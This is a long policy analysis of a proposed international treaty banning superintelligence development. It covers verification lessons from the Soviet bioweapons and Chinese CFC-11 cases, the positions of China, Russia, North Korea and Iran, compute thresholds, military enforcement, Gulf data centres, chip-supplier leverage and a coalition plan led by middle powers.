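The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an agency that claimed to do civilian research. Some estimates put the programme's peak workforce at up to about 60,000. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they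 learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The MIRI team estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers in total, so a secret AI project could be far smaller than the Soviet biological weapons programme. This is a strong reason to want inspections, which can be informative even when the host tries to obstruct them. In January 1991, American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites and concluded that the institutes had worked on biological weapons, although their hosts denied it.

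Soviet leaders knew that their own weapon had killed Soviet citizens in the leak at Sverdlovsk, yet the programme continued for another decade. They presumably thought that better safety measures would prevent another leak. A government could draw the same conclusion from an AI accident, particularly one it had kept secret, so an AI disaster might not frighten governments into stopping.

The Chinese case concerns CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop making it by 2010. In 2018 American government scientists reported that global emissions since 2012 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade, a rise of roughly a quarter. A year later, researchers using air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern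 China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. Local governments in these two provinces had under-reported air pollution and disabled monitors.

Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019 the region's emissions had fallen back at least to their level before 2013.

There is no sign that Beijing ordered the violation. The factories used CFC-11 because it was cheap, and the central government acted once foreign scientists had published the evidence. This supports the argument that China could break a ban through local corruption without its leaders deciding to. It also shows that Beijing will correct such a violation when outsiders can prove it and China gains nothing by protecting the offenders. Beijing would have more reason to protect a secret AI project run by the army.

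Both violations took longer to uncover than an AI treaty could allow. Foreign governments needed about seventeen years to learn the extent of the Soviet programme, and scientists took about six to report the rise in CFC-11. A state that seized 100,000 H100s could repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in about five months. Air monitoring would not help, because a training run releases nothing comparable to a gas that drifts across borders. Governments would need people or instruments inside the data centres.

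### Inspectors in Chinese factories

China has more experience of foreign inspectors than its nuclear record suggests. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit industrial plants to check that they aren't making chemical weapons. China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, or about 25 a year since the treaty took effect in 1997. That is more than any other member, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a policy paper from China's State Council Information Office. Of these inspections, 508 were at civilian plants, and some of the rest were presumably visits to chemical weapons that Japanese troops left behind in the Second World War.

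China also does not seem to resent the system. In a paper on industrial inspections, China (2023) judged that the system had "performed effectively overall" and had helped members trust one another. China (2025) told the OPCW that it pays over 20% of the organisation's budget, the second-largest share.

China lets foreign inspectors into its chemical plants, which is the best evidence that it might let them into its data centres. It has the world's largest chemical industry, and chemical plants have trade secrets too. Chinese officials have evidently decided that they can protect those secrets during inspections.

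China also gained from joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires Japan to pay to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China. China Daily treats this as a question of sovereignty and of reckoning with the Japanese invasion. China declared no chemical weapons of its own, so its armed forces had little to lose by joining.

MIRI's draft would require much more than OPCW inspections do. OPCW inspectors usually spend one to four days at an industrial plant, and they work for an international organisation with almost 200 members. The draft provides for continuous monitoring of data centres, possibly by resident inspectors, and an American official would have to approve every medium-sized training run.

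Rivals have accepted resident inspectors before. Soviet leaders rejected most on-site inspections for decades as a cover for spying, but they changed their minds within a few years under Gorbachev. After he and Reagan signed a missile treaty in 1987, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. China's present reluctance to allow inspections of its nuclear sites therefore need not be permanent.

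For now, China is strongly reluctant to disclose details of its nuclear forces. Its 2025 policy paper says that each country should decide how much to reveal about its nuclear forces, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most. Declared intentions would be of little use under a ban on superintelligence, because they are easy to fake. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found only a limited explanation of China's nuclear build-up in the policy paper. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, wrote that detailed openness "was never likely".

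China's position on inspections varies with the weapon. China and Russia's draft treaty against weapons in space leaves verification to a possible later agreement. But China supports adding legally binding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected a draft of such a system in 2001, so China has never had to show whether it would accept these inspections in practice.

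### Interviews and surprise visits

OPCW inspectors already have the right to interview staff at the plants they visit, with a representative of the host government present. MIRI's draft also lets the home state sit in on interviews, so this part would not be entirely new to China. But the draft covers former researchers and people in related fields as well as employees of declared sites. An engineer who knew of a secret project would have to reveal it in front of a Chinese official, and China's espionage law is very broad. Such interviews might expose inconsistencies between people's accounts, but few people would volunteer what they knew.

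China was also unwilling to open its laboratories to foreigners after the outbreak of Covid-19. In July 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origins of the virus, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Beijing may have been hiding something, or it may have resented the suspicion. Either way, it refused access when other countries most wanted it, and an AI treaty would need to work at such times.

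Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. In its *Position Paper* (2008) on these inspections, China accepts them as an "important and unique verification tool", but asks members to make every effort to settle their concerns by consultation first. It also calls for penalties against countries that abuse the right to request one. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, so nobody knows how China would respond to one.

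China raised the same worry during the test-ban negotiations. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* names possible abuse of on-site inspections as one of the two issues on which China held out longest. The United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996) reports that China wanted requests for inspections to rest mainly on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations. China wanted intelligence gathered by individual countries to play only a supplementary role, because some countries had much better intelligence than others. Under the final treaty, an inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

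Chinese negotiators would probably make both demands in talks on an AI treaty. The second would be hard for the United States to accept, because under MIRI's draft, tips about a hidden cluster would often come from American intelligence, and there is no network of stations that could detect one from outside the country.

MIRI's draft would give China a veto, which would address the worry about abuse. China complained in November 2025 that OPCW members resort too easily to voting, and no one could outvote it under MIRI's draft. But China might then formally accept challenge inspections and block any that mattered.

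The deadline for admitting inspectors would also be new. Under the chemical treaty, a government can take more than four days to let inspectors into a challenged site after they arrive in the country. MIRI's draft allows 24 hours. In four days, the operators of a large data centre could easily erase the records of what they had been training, though they could not empty the building.

### Why superintelligence is a different case

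China has had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years, and its leaders have good reason to think that the weapons have made the country safer. So its refusal in 1963 to give up the bomb made sense as a way to survive. If Xi came to believe that a superintelligence would kill whoever built it, he would have no such reason to refuse a ban, and China's nuclear record would understate its willingness to sign.

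In other respects, the nuclear record may make China seem more likely to join a ban than it is. China could stop testing bombs without closing a factory or slowing its economy. But hospitals, search engines and online shops also use AI chips, so a limit on them would affect companies and officials who have nothing to do with weapons.

Chemical weapons are a closer comparison. The chemical treaty lets factories use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics under inspection. A plant that switched to making weapons would usually need different equipment, and it would leave chemical traces that inspectors could find weeks later. But the operators of a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a prohibited model on the same machines. Most chemical inspections in China last a day, and a data centre inspection that short could miss the switch.

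## Russia, North Korea and Iran

Even if the United States and China agreed on a ban and kept to it, other governments could refuse to join. Russia, North Korea and Iran are obvious candidates, because all three have long been at odds with Washington and are used to living under sanctions. None of them is near the front of AI development, so how much a refusal would matter depends on what they could build with the chips they have or could smuggle.

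### What a holdout could do with its chips

An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and 16 would need about five years. The MIRI team estimates two years for 16 chips because it assumes less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast, and slightly more efficient use of the chips.

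| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored | 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| Three biggest machines of the Russian company Yandex in 2021 | About 1,200 | 24 days | 33 years |
| Servers that one Indian company sent to Russia in 2024 | Up to 8,900 | 3 days | 4.5 years |
| What $1.5 billion would buy at 2025 prices | 48,000 | 15 hours | 10 months |

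The draft would limit new training runs to 10^24 FLOP, but that limit is not the point at which superintelligence appears. The largest runs of 2025, shown in the last column, used about 500 times as much computation without producing it.

A holdout could start from the powerful models that companies have already released for anyone to download, and it could ignore the ban on research. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, after five years 1,000 H100s could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about two months. But that rate of progress came from thousands of researchers with enormous numbers of chips, and a ban would have stopped most of them. One poor or isolated country would probably progress much more slowly. A small holdout is therefore a bigger worry if the ban lasts decades than in its first few years.

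### Russia

President Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. But on 26 November 2026 he told a Moscow conference that the situation had changed "radically" and that having even the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. If Putin believes this, he has less reason to race for ASI, though the belief is also convenient for him because Russia is far behind.

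Putin still wants Russia to train its own large models. He proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036 and warned against depending on foreign technology that someone abroad could switch off with a "button". A year earlier, he had called for a national task force on Russian models, which he considered vital to sovereignty (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). He also plans to power more AI computing with nuclear energy (Nuclear Engineering International, *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*). A ban would leave Russia with the models it had when the treaty took effect, and Russians who wanted better ones would have to use American or Chinese models. Putin says models trained on foreign values pass those values on to millions of users, so he would dislike this dependence more than giving up superintelligence, which he has not said he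 wants.

Putin has been warmer about international rules. On 1 October he said it would be very good to work out timely rules for using AI "in the interests of all humanity", according to RT's *Путин: миру нужно своевременно выработать правила использования ИИ* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit in November, RT quoted him as saying he, Trump and Xi had broadly agreed to look at certain uses of AI to keep them from threatening security. Both remarks concern how people use AI. According to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026), he wanted to define what AI agents may not do without human supervision. At the same Moscow conference, he also said that trying to block technologies was "simply impossible". He was talking about rules inside Russia, but the remark doesn't suggest much enthusiasm for a worldwide ban.

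Russia has been less cooperative in its UN votes than Putin's speeches suggest. In 2023 it was one of five countries to oppose a resolution on autonomous weapons, on which North Korea and Iran abstained, according to Computer Weekly. It opposed another in 2024 because the text pursued "an unacceptable goal", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). Russia prefers to discuss such weapons in a separate forum that works by consensus, where it can block any result. Also in 2024, a UN committee voted 165 to 2 for a resolution encouraging states to address the risks of military AI. Russia and North Korea voted against it and Iran abstained, according to the United Nations.

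By December 2025 more states were voting with Russia against UN resolutions on military AI. The General Assembly approved informal talks in Geneva on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia and North Korea among the five, according to the United Nations. All three also voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, as did Britain and France, while China abstained (the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions; RSIS 2026). The American delegation objected that the text on military AI could lead towards "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia's votes therefore don't set it apart from the United States, which would have to propose the ban. They do suggest that Russia would resist any process it could not veto, and MIRI's draft gives vetoes only to the United States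 and China.

Russia's conduct under New START is a more serious warning. The treaty let each side inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to the limits on warheads. The United States then stopped sharing its own data. In 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired.

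Russia may have kept that promise, but American officials could no longer carry out inspections to confirm it. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but they can't show what a data centre is computing, so a Russian promise to obey an AI ban would give little assurance without inspections. Russia suspended cooperation on nuclear weapons because of an unrelated dispute, and it could do the same with AI.

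For now Russia could not get far towards superintelligence alone. Yandex's three biggest machines contained about 3,800 A100s, an older Nvidia chip about a third as fast as an H100. In 2024 Bloomberg reported trade records showing that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 advanced servers, each designed to hold eight AI chips. Russia has probably obtained more since, though there seems to be no reliable public total. Its own factories can't make up the shortfall. Russia's main chipmaker works at about 90 nanometres, while the draft treats chips made at 28 nanometres or finer as advanced.

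Russia would lose less than China by joining, because it has little hope of winning a race to superintelligence. In the payoff example, the weaker side gained most when everyone stopped. Russia would probably bargain for a seat on the council and relief from sanctions. I am less confident that it would let inspectors stay through the next crisis.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003, after expelling the inspectors. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea said one day was enough. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and five more by 2017, and now has an estimated 50 warheads. In 2025 its vice foreign minister accused South Korea of lacking "common sense" for refusing to accept the North as a nuclear power, and the North Korean government called denuclearisation a "pipedream" (Regan, 2025,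 *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*).

A ban on superintelligence would not require North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. The country has few AI chips to declare, so it could sign without giving up much, perhaps in return for food, fuel or an end to some sanctions. Admitting inspectors would be harder, because North Korea is one of the most closed countries in the world. It might also sign, take the benefits and then leave, as it did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

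North Korea's AI research looks modest. Its scientists have published work on machine learning for war games and nuclear reactor safety, and in 2025 state media showed Kim Jong Un watching tests of attack drones that it said used AI. There is no public sign of a large training run.

North Korea could afford the chips for a large AI cluster. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At the MIRI team's price of roughly $31,000 a chip, that would buy about 48,000 H100s. North Korea would still have to smuggle them in, find engineers to run them and supply about 70 megawatts of power in a country short of electricity. It would also have to hide the site. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and this one would be much larger.

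A cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million and might escape notice. It could train a model above the draft's limit every month, but it would need 40 years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025. North Korean hackers would probably do better to steal a finished model from an American or Chinese company. A stolen model would give Kim a dangerous tool for cyberattacks, but not a superintelligence unless someone else had already built one.

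### Iran

Iran has a different reason to distrust a ban, having seen the United States abandon the 2015 nuclear deal. In August 2024 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told the new cabinet that powerful countries might one day create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency and make others ask permission to go beyond a certain level. He wanted Iran to master the technology first. MIRI's draft, with its inspectors and two-member council, resembles the system he warned about.

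The United States was at war with Iran in November 2026, and ships in the Strait of Hormuz had come under attack, according to The Straits Times. Iran would be very unlikely to give American officials a register of its data centres in those conditions. It might be more willing to give one to China. China and Russia have both supported Iran through trade during the war, which gives them influence there that Washington lacks.

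There seems to be no reliable public estimate of Iran's AI chips. Its government unveiled a prototype national AI platform in 2025, but decades of sanctions have kept it from buying advanced hardware openly. Unless it has a large hidden stock, Iran is in roughly North Korea's position. It could exceed the training limit with about 1,000 smuggled chips, but that would still be far too few for the largest training runs.

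### What sanctions could do

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares hope that a coalition of countries would change a holdout's incentives. Their example coalition includes Russia, along with the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Britain.

North Korea is the hardest case for this argument. China, Russia and the United States all voted for the new sanctions that the Security Council passed after each of North Korea's six nuclear tests. North Korea kept testing nuclear weapons until 2017 and continued its missile programme long after. Scher and colleagues admit that the consequences of leaving the treaty "did not prove sufficient". The coalition then weakened. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the existing ones. That same year Russia signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea,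 which later sent troops to fight against Ukraine.

MIRI can fairly reply that those governments never thought a North Korean bomb would kill them all. China tolerated the bomb partly because it feared North Korea's collapse more. If Chinese leaders believed their own lives depended on stopping North Korea, they could cut off most of its trade.

Sanctions can also restrict chips more easily than uranium. North Korea can mine and enrich uranium at home, but none of the three countries can make an H100 or anything close to it. The coalition therefore wouldn't need to persuade Kim to join as long as it could keep chips out. If China joined the ban, Russia would also lose its most important alternative to Western suppliers. Smugglers would still get some chips through, but a few thousand a year would not be enough to fill a modern data centre quickly, and some would need replacing as they wore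 out.

This is probably the best part of MIRI's answer. It relies more on restricting the supply of chips than on persuading these states to join, and it would become much weaker if a small number of chips could one day train a dangerous AI.

### What the June 2025 strike achieved

If sanctions failed, the draft would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. They could not use this as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government, and an attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. A single member could act on evidence it considered credible. The council would review the attack, but the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself. A holdout would not be bound by the members' promise not to retaliate for a justified attack.

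The American attack on Iran that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a precedent came nine days after Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. On 22 June 2025 American bombers dropped 14 of their largest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

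The strikes did heavy damage. President Trump said they had obliterated the sites, but an early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear program back only a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, and inspectors could no longer verify where it was. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors within two weeks of the strikes. European governments brought back UN sanctions that September, and by November 2026 the United States was fighting Iran again.

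The strike is good evidence that a powerful country will use force against a technology it fears and can delay it, but poor evidence that force can stop it permanently. MIRI wants a halt that may last decades. If each attack gained only a year or two, a coalition would have to keep attacking to maintain the halt.

A strike on a data centre might set Iran back for longer than a strike on a centrifuge plant, because Iran can build new centrifuges but could not replace its chips if the embargo held. But chips are easy to move. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes, so a government that expected an attack could load them onto a few lorries. It could also keep copies of its models elsewhere.

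Using force can also leave the attacker with less information about the target. Scher and colleagues also cite Operation Desert Fox, the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A coalition that had bombed a country's data centres and lost its inspectors there could likewise wrongly conclude that the country had a secret AI project.

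### Attacking a nuclear-armed state

North Korea and Russia, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons. In 1994, when North Korea had at most one or two bombs, the Clinton administration considered bombing its main reactor site but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. An attack on North Korea now would risk nuclear retaliation, and perhaps war with Russia, which signed a mutual defense treaty with the North in 2024.

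Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Ukraine has struck Russian air bases, including some that housed nuclear-capable bombers, and India and Pakistan bombed each other in May 2025. Neither conflict has led to the use of a nuclear weapon. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and India and Pakistan stopped after four days. It would be reckless to assume that Kim would show the same restraint if he thought an attack on North Korea was the start of an invasion.

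In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that saving the human race would justify limited military action "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate", though they hope that a clear enough threat would never have to be carried out. Scher and colleagues likewise compare the danger from a single ASI to that of a mass nuclear exchange.

Whether a leader would attack a holdout depends on how likely they think ASI is to kill everyone and how close the holdout is to building it. Suppose the holdout has a 2% chance of building ASI. An attack would certainly stop it but has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, which the leader considers half as bad as extinction. If the leader thinks ASI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the holdout poses a 0.4% risk of extinction. The attack carries the equivalent of a 0.5% risk, so this leader wouldn't attack. A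 leader who puts the chance at 99% would attack, because the holdout then poses a risk of almost 2%.

North Korea probably has few chips, so its chance of building ASI soon is likely far below 2%, and even a very frightened leader might prefer continued monitoring and a tighter embargo to bombing. The chance would be higher for a country with tens of thousands of chips and good engineers. Russia is the most likely of the three to become such a country, and it would also be the most dangerous for the coalition to bomb. Persuading Russia to join early would be much safer than trying to stop it later, even if that meant adding a third veto to the council.

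## Gulf states and other countries with chips, factories or data centres

Russia, North Korea and Iran could weaken a ban by staying out of it. Other countries matter because of their data centres or chip industries. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar, India, Malaysia and France host large AI data centres or plan to, and could lose part of that investment under a ban. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make the chips, memory and machines that advanced AI projects need. They could lose sales, but they could also stop other countries from adding computing power.

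### Data centres in the Gulf

The largest Gulf project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, which would need about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42, an Emirati technology group, is building a 1-gigawatt cluster there called Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. At full size, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Most of the campus is still only planned. The first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026, and *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings by August.

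The war with Iran has changed the UAE's plans for its AI data centre. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the country during the fighting. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising it (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The new design replaces the single campus with a scattered network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026).

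Even the first phase would be large enough to worry the members of a ban. Nvidia's GB300 chips need roughly 2 to 3 kilowatts each, including cooling, and are each about as fast as two and a half H100s. So 200 megawatts could run about 175,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their rated speed, they could repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in two to three months. If the UAE refused to join and controlled all those chips, it would be a more serious holdout than Russia.

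The UAE probably would not control all the advanced chips on its territory. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Washington had provisionally agreed to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The November 2026 chip rule adds further licensing requirements for the UAE, with exemptions for some companies. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says his country is "all in on American tech" and not hedging, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

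Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025. Humain and Nvidia planned up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There seems to be no reliable public count of how many of the chips are running.

In 2025 France announced €109 billion of mostly private AI investment, Google promised $15 billion for an AI hub in southern India, and Qatar formed a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Malaysia's Johor state already has many data centres, some of which serve Chinese companies. France has the most to lose from a ban of these four countries, because its company Mistral trains general-purpose models and could no longer build larger ones.

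### What a ban would do to the investment

If a Gulf state joined MIRI's draft agreement, nobody could train frontier models in its data centres, but the owners could keep selling access to existing models and replacing worn-out chips.

This would allow much of what the UAE says it wants. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Al Otaiba claims that the campus could serve about half the world's population. Neither goal requires training a new frontier model in Abu Dhabi.

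The data centres might still earn less than their owners expect. Inspectors could require slower cables between their chips to hinder training, which with 2025 algorithms needs far more traffic between chips than running a finished model does. Competition would also increase if companies elsewhere had to stop training and used those chips to serve customers instead, and the price of AI services would probably fall. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, but only about $2 billion of that on serving customers.

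A ban would mostly spare the campus's first 200 megawatts, but it could remove much of the reason to build the other 4.8 gigawatts. Gulf governments would therefore find it easier to agree to a ban now than after paying for the whole campus.

The Gulf states' shares in American companies might lose more value than their buildings would. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX was an early investor in the American Stargate project, and UA.News reports that Gulf funds are helping to finance AI infrastructure in the United States. Investors have paid high prices for such companies because they expect much better models. If those prices collapsed, the Gulf states would not recover their losses, however much of the treaty's computing power they received.

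The UAE's plan to scatter its sites so that Iran cannot easily destroy them also conflicts with the draft. Members may not keep chips in so many places that inspectors cannot monitor them, and the treaty's technical body could order a country to move its chips into fewer sites. Scher and colleagues favour concentration partly because other members could more easily watch the chips and disable them if a government broke the agreement. The draft allows countries to move chips without advance notice in an emergency, but not to keep them permanently too scattered to inspect.

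### What could buy the hosts' consent

MIRI suggests offering members access to shared computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Poorer countries would also get technical assistance and help with monitoring costs. Under the draft, the United States and China would at first pay the whole regular budget, so a small country could join without contributing to it. These benefits might attract a government with few chips, but they would matter little to Abu Dhabi, which has its own chips and plenty of money.

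The penalties would matter more to the UAE. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, which would cut G42 off from most of the customers it hopes to win. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from If Anyone Builds It, would also allow only members to own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips. Since the United States and China would both be in the ban, a host country that refused to join would have no other large supplier.

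A security guarantee might be the best inducement for the UAE, because it would offer protection that the country can't get by buying chips. The UAE already has close military ties with the United States, but those did not stop Iranian drones. China trades heavily with Iran and might be able to press it not to attack declared data centres. China has little reason to do this for an American-backed project today, but it would have more if Chinese inspectors worked at the sites and Chinese companies could buy services from them. No one appears to have proposed such a guarantee, and Iran might ignore it in a war.

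The Gulf states would probably join a ban that the US and China both supported, provided they could keep selling AI services. The bigger risk is that a host country joins reluctantly and doesn't check closely what its data centres' tenants are doing. American and Chinese companies already rent computing abroad, so a company facing strict inspections at home might try to move a secret project to a country with looser ones. A very large project would be hard to hide. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the UAE.

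### The suppliers' veto

Making an advanced AI chip requires parts and machines from several countries, and production stops if any one of them is missing. A government can therefore block new computing capacity by refusing export licences for parts or machines that only its companies can make.

| Supplier | What its companies make | When a refusal would take effect | Possible ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
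| Taiwan | Most advanced AI processors, at TSMC | Within months | TSMC's factory in Arizona |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, at SK Hynix and Samsung | Within months | The American company Micron |
| Netherlands | All extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, at ASML | Years for machine sales, sooner if ASML stopped repairs | Older machines, at higher cost |
| Japan | Chemicals and equipment used alongside ASML's machines | Probably months | Few quick ones |

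The Dutch government has used this power since 2019, when, at American urging, it declined to let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. China can still make AI chips with older machines, though less efficiently.

A supplier boycott would not affect chips that customers already have. American companies own enough to repeat the largest training runs of 2025 many times, and most of those chips will last several years. A boycott could keep future projects smaller than planned, but could not stop one about to succeed.

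Stopping the exports would also cost Taiwan most of the money TSMC earns from AI accelerators. TSMC told investors that these chips brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue of about $122 billion, or more than $20 billion. Any retaliation would add to the loss.

MIRI's draft would cost the suppliers less than a full boycott, because factories could keep making chips. But the treaty's council could limit production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow "modest expansion". If the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling each year and a chip lasts four years, factories must make 125 new chips a year for every 100 in use. If the stock stopped growing, they would need to make only 25, a fall of 80%. TSMC would still sell processors for phones and laptops, but ASML might suffer more, since a chipmaker with spare capacity has little reason to order new machines.

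Suppliers would also give up some of their power. China could use its veto over transfers of chip-making equipment to stop ASML from selling a machine to TSMC. The council might also have to approve sales to Samsung, and to Micron in the United States. Taiwan would find this especially hard to accept, because Beijing claims the island as its territory.

MIRI compares Taiwan's place in the agreement to its nuclear inspections, which rest on an arrangement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But that agency does not give China a veto over Taiwan's purchases. A workable agreement would probably need to guarantee TSMC's supplies and keep Chinese officials out of its factories. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could ask for seats on the council, which Scher and colleagues say might expand to include states with "specific leverage" over AI.

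### Starting without Washington and Beijing

In 2025 the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI proposed that middle powers start a ban themselves. Middle powers are countries with some economic or military weight but little chance of building superintelligence first. If they do nothing, they have to hope that whoever builds it first can control it and will respect their independence.

Under the plan, these countries would adopt rules like those in MIRI's draft and restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would then publish a list of dangerous AI activities and the penalty for each, rising from tighter export controls to sanctions and then complete economic isolation. All members would impose the penalties together, so that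 a superpower could not easily retaliate against just one of them. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence and attack.

The plan relies on countries having more to lose by staying outside as others join, until the United States or China decides to join. The other superpower would then face a coalition that included its main rival, and would have strong reasons to follow.

Middle powers have a good reason to want a ban. In the earlier payoff example, a country that can't win gets −10 if a hostile state controls ASI and −100 if there is a catastrophe, so it prefers a ban whatever the chance of catastrophe. But a close American ally might expect to benefit from an American victory. If Japan valued that outcome at +3, it would still prefer a ban once it put the chance of catastrophe above about 3%, compared with about 9% for the two rivals in the example. So allies may want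 a ban before Washington does, but they might not dare to force one on it.

The membership target, which covers both output and population, is hard to reach. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan together have about 7% of world output and less than 3% of its people, so a coalition could include every key supplier and still be too small to begin. The European Union and Japan would meet the output target but have only about 7% of the world's population, so they would need India or several other very populous countries to join. That coalition could meet both targets without including TSMC.

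The United States could also pressure members one at a time. It has troops in Japan and South Korea, Taiwan depends on its support against China, and the light sources in ASML's best machines come from California. One of the people behind the plan accepts that this is a serious problem and suggests heavy penalties for members that defect. But South Korea would probably fear losing American protection more than any penalty the other members could impose.

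A dispute in late 2025 showed how vulnerable a middle power can be to economic retaliation. The Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. European carmakers warned that they might run out of parts, and within two months the Dutch government suspended its order. Nexperia makes simple chips, and the dispute had nothing to do with a ban on superintelligence. But a boycott of American and Chinese AI companies would invite retaliation from both countries.

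In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". He calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that would greatly reward each member for defecting. He would rather middle powers protect themselves from the misuse of AI and from losing their industries to it. Forethought, a research group, has published another alternative, in which middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China and bargain for access to its AI. They would build up factories and robotics to keep some leverage, and seek assurances that a superintelligence would refuse to crush them.

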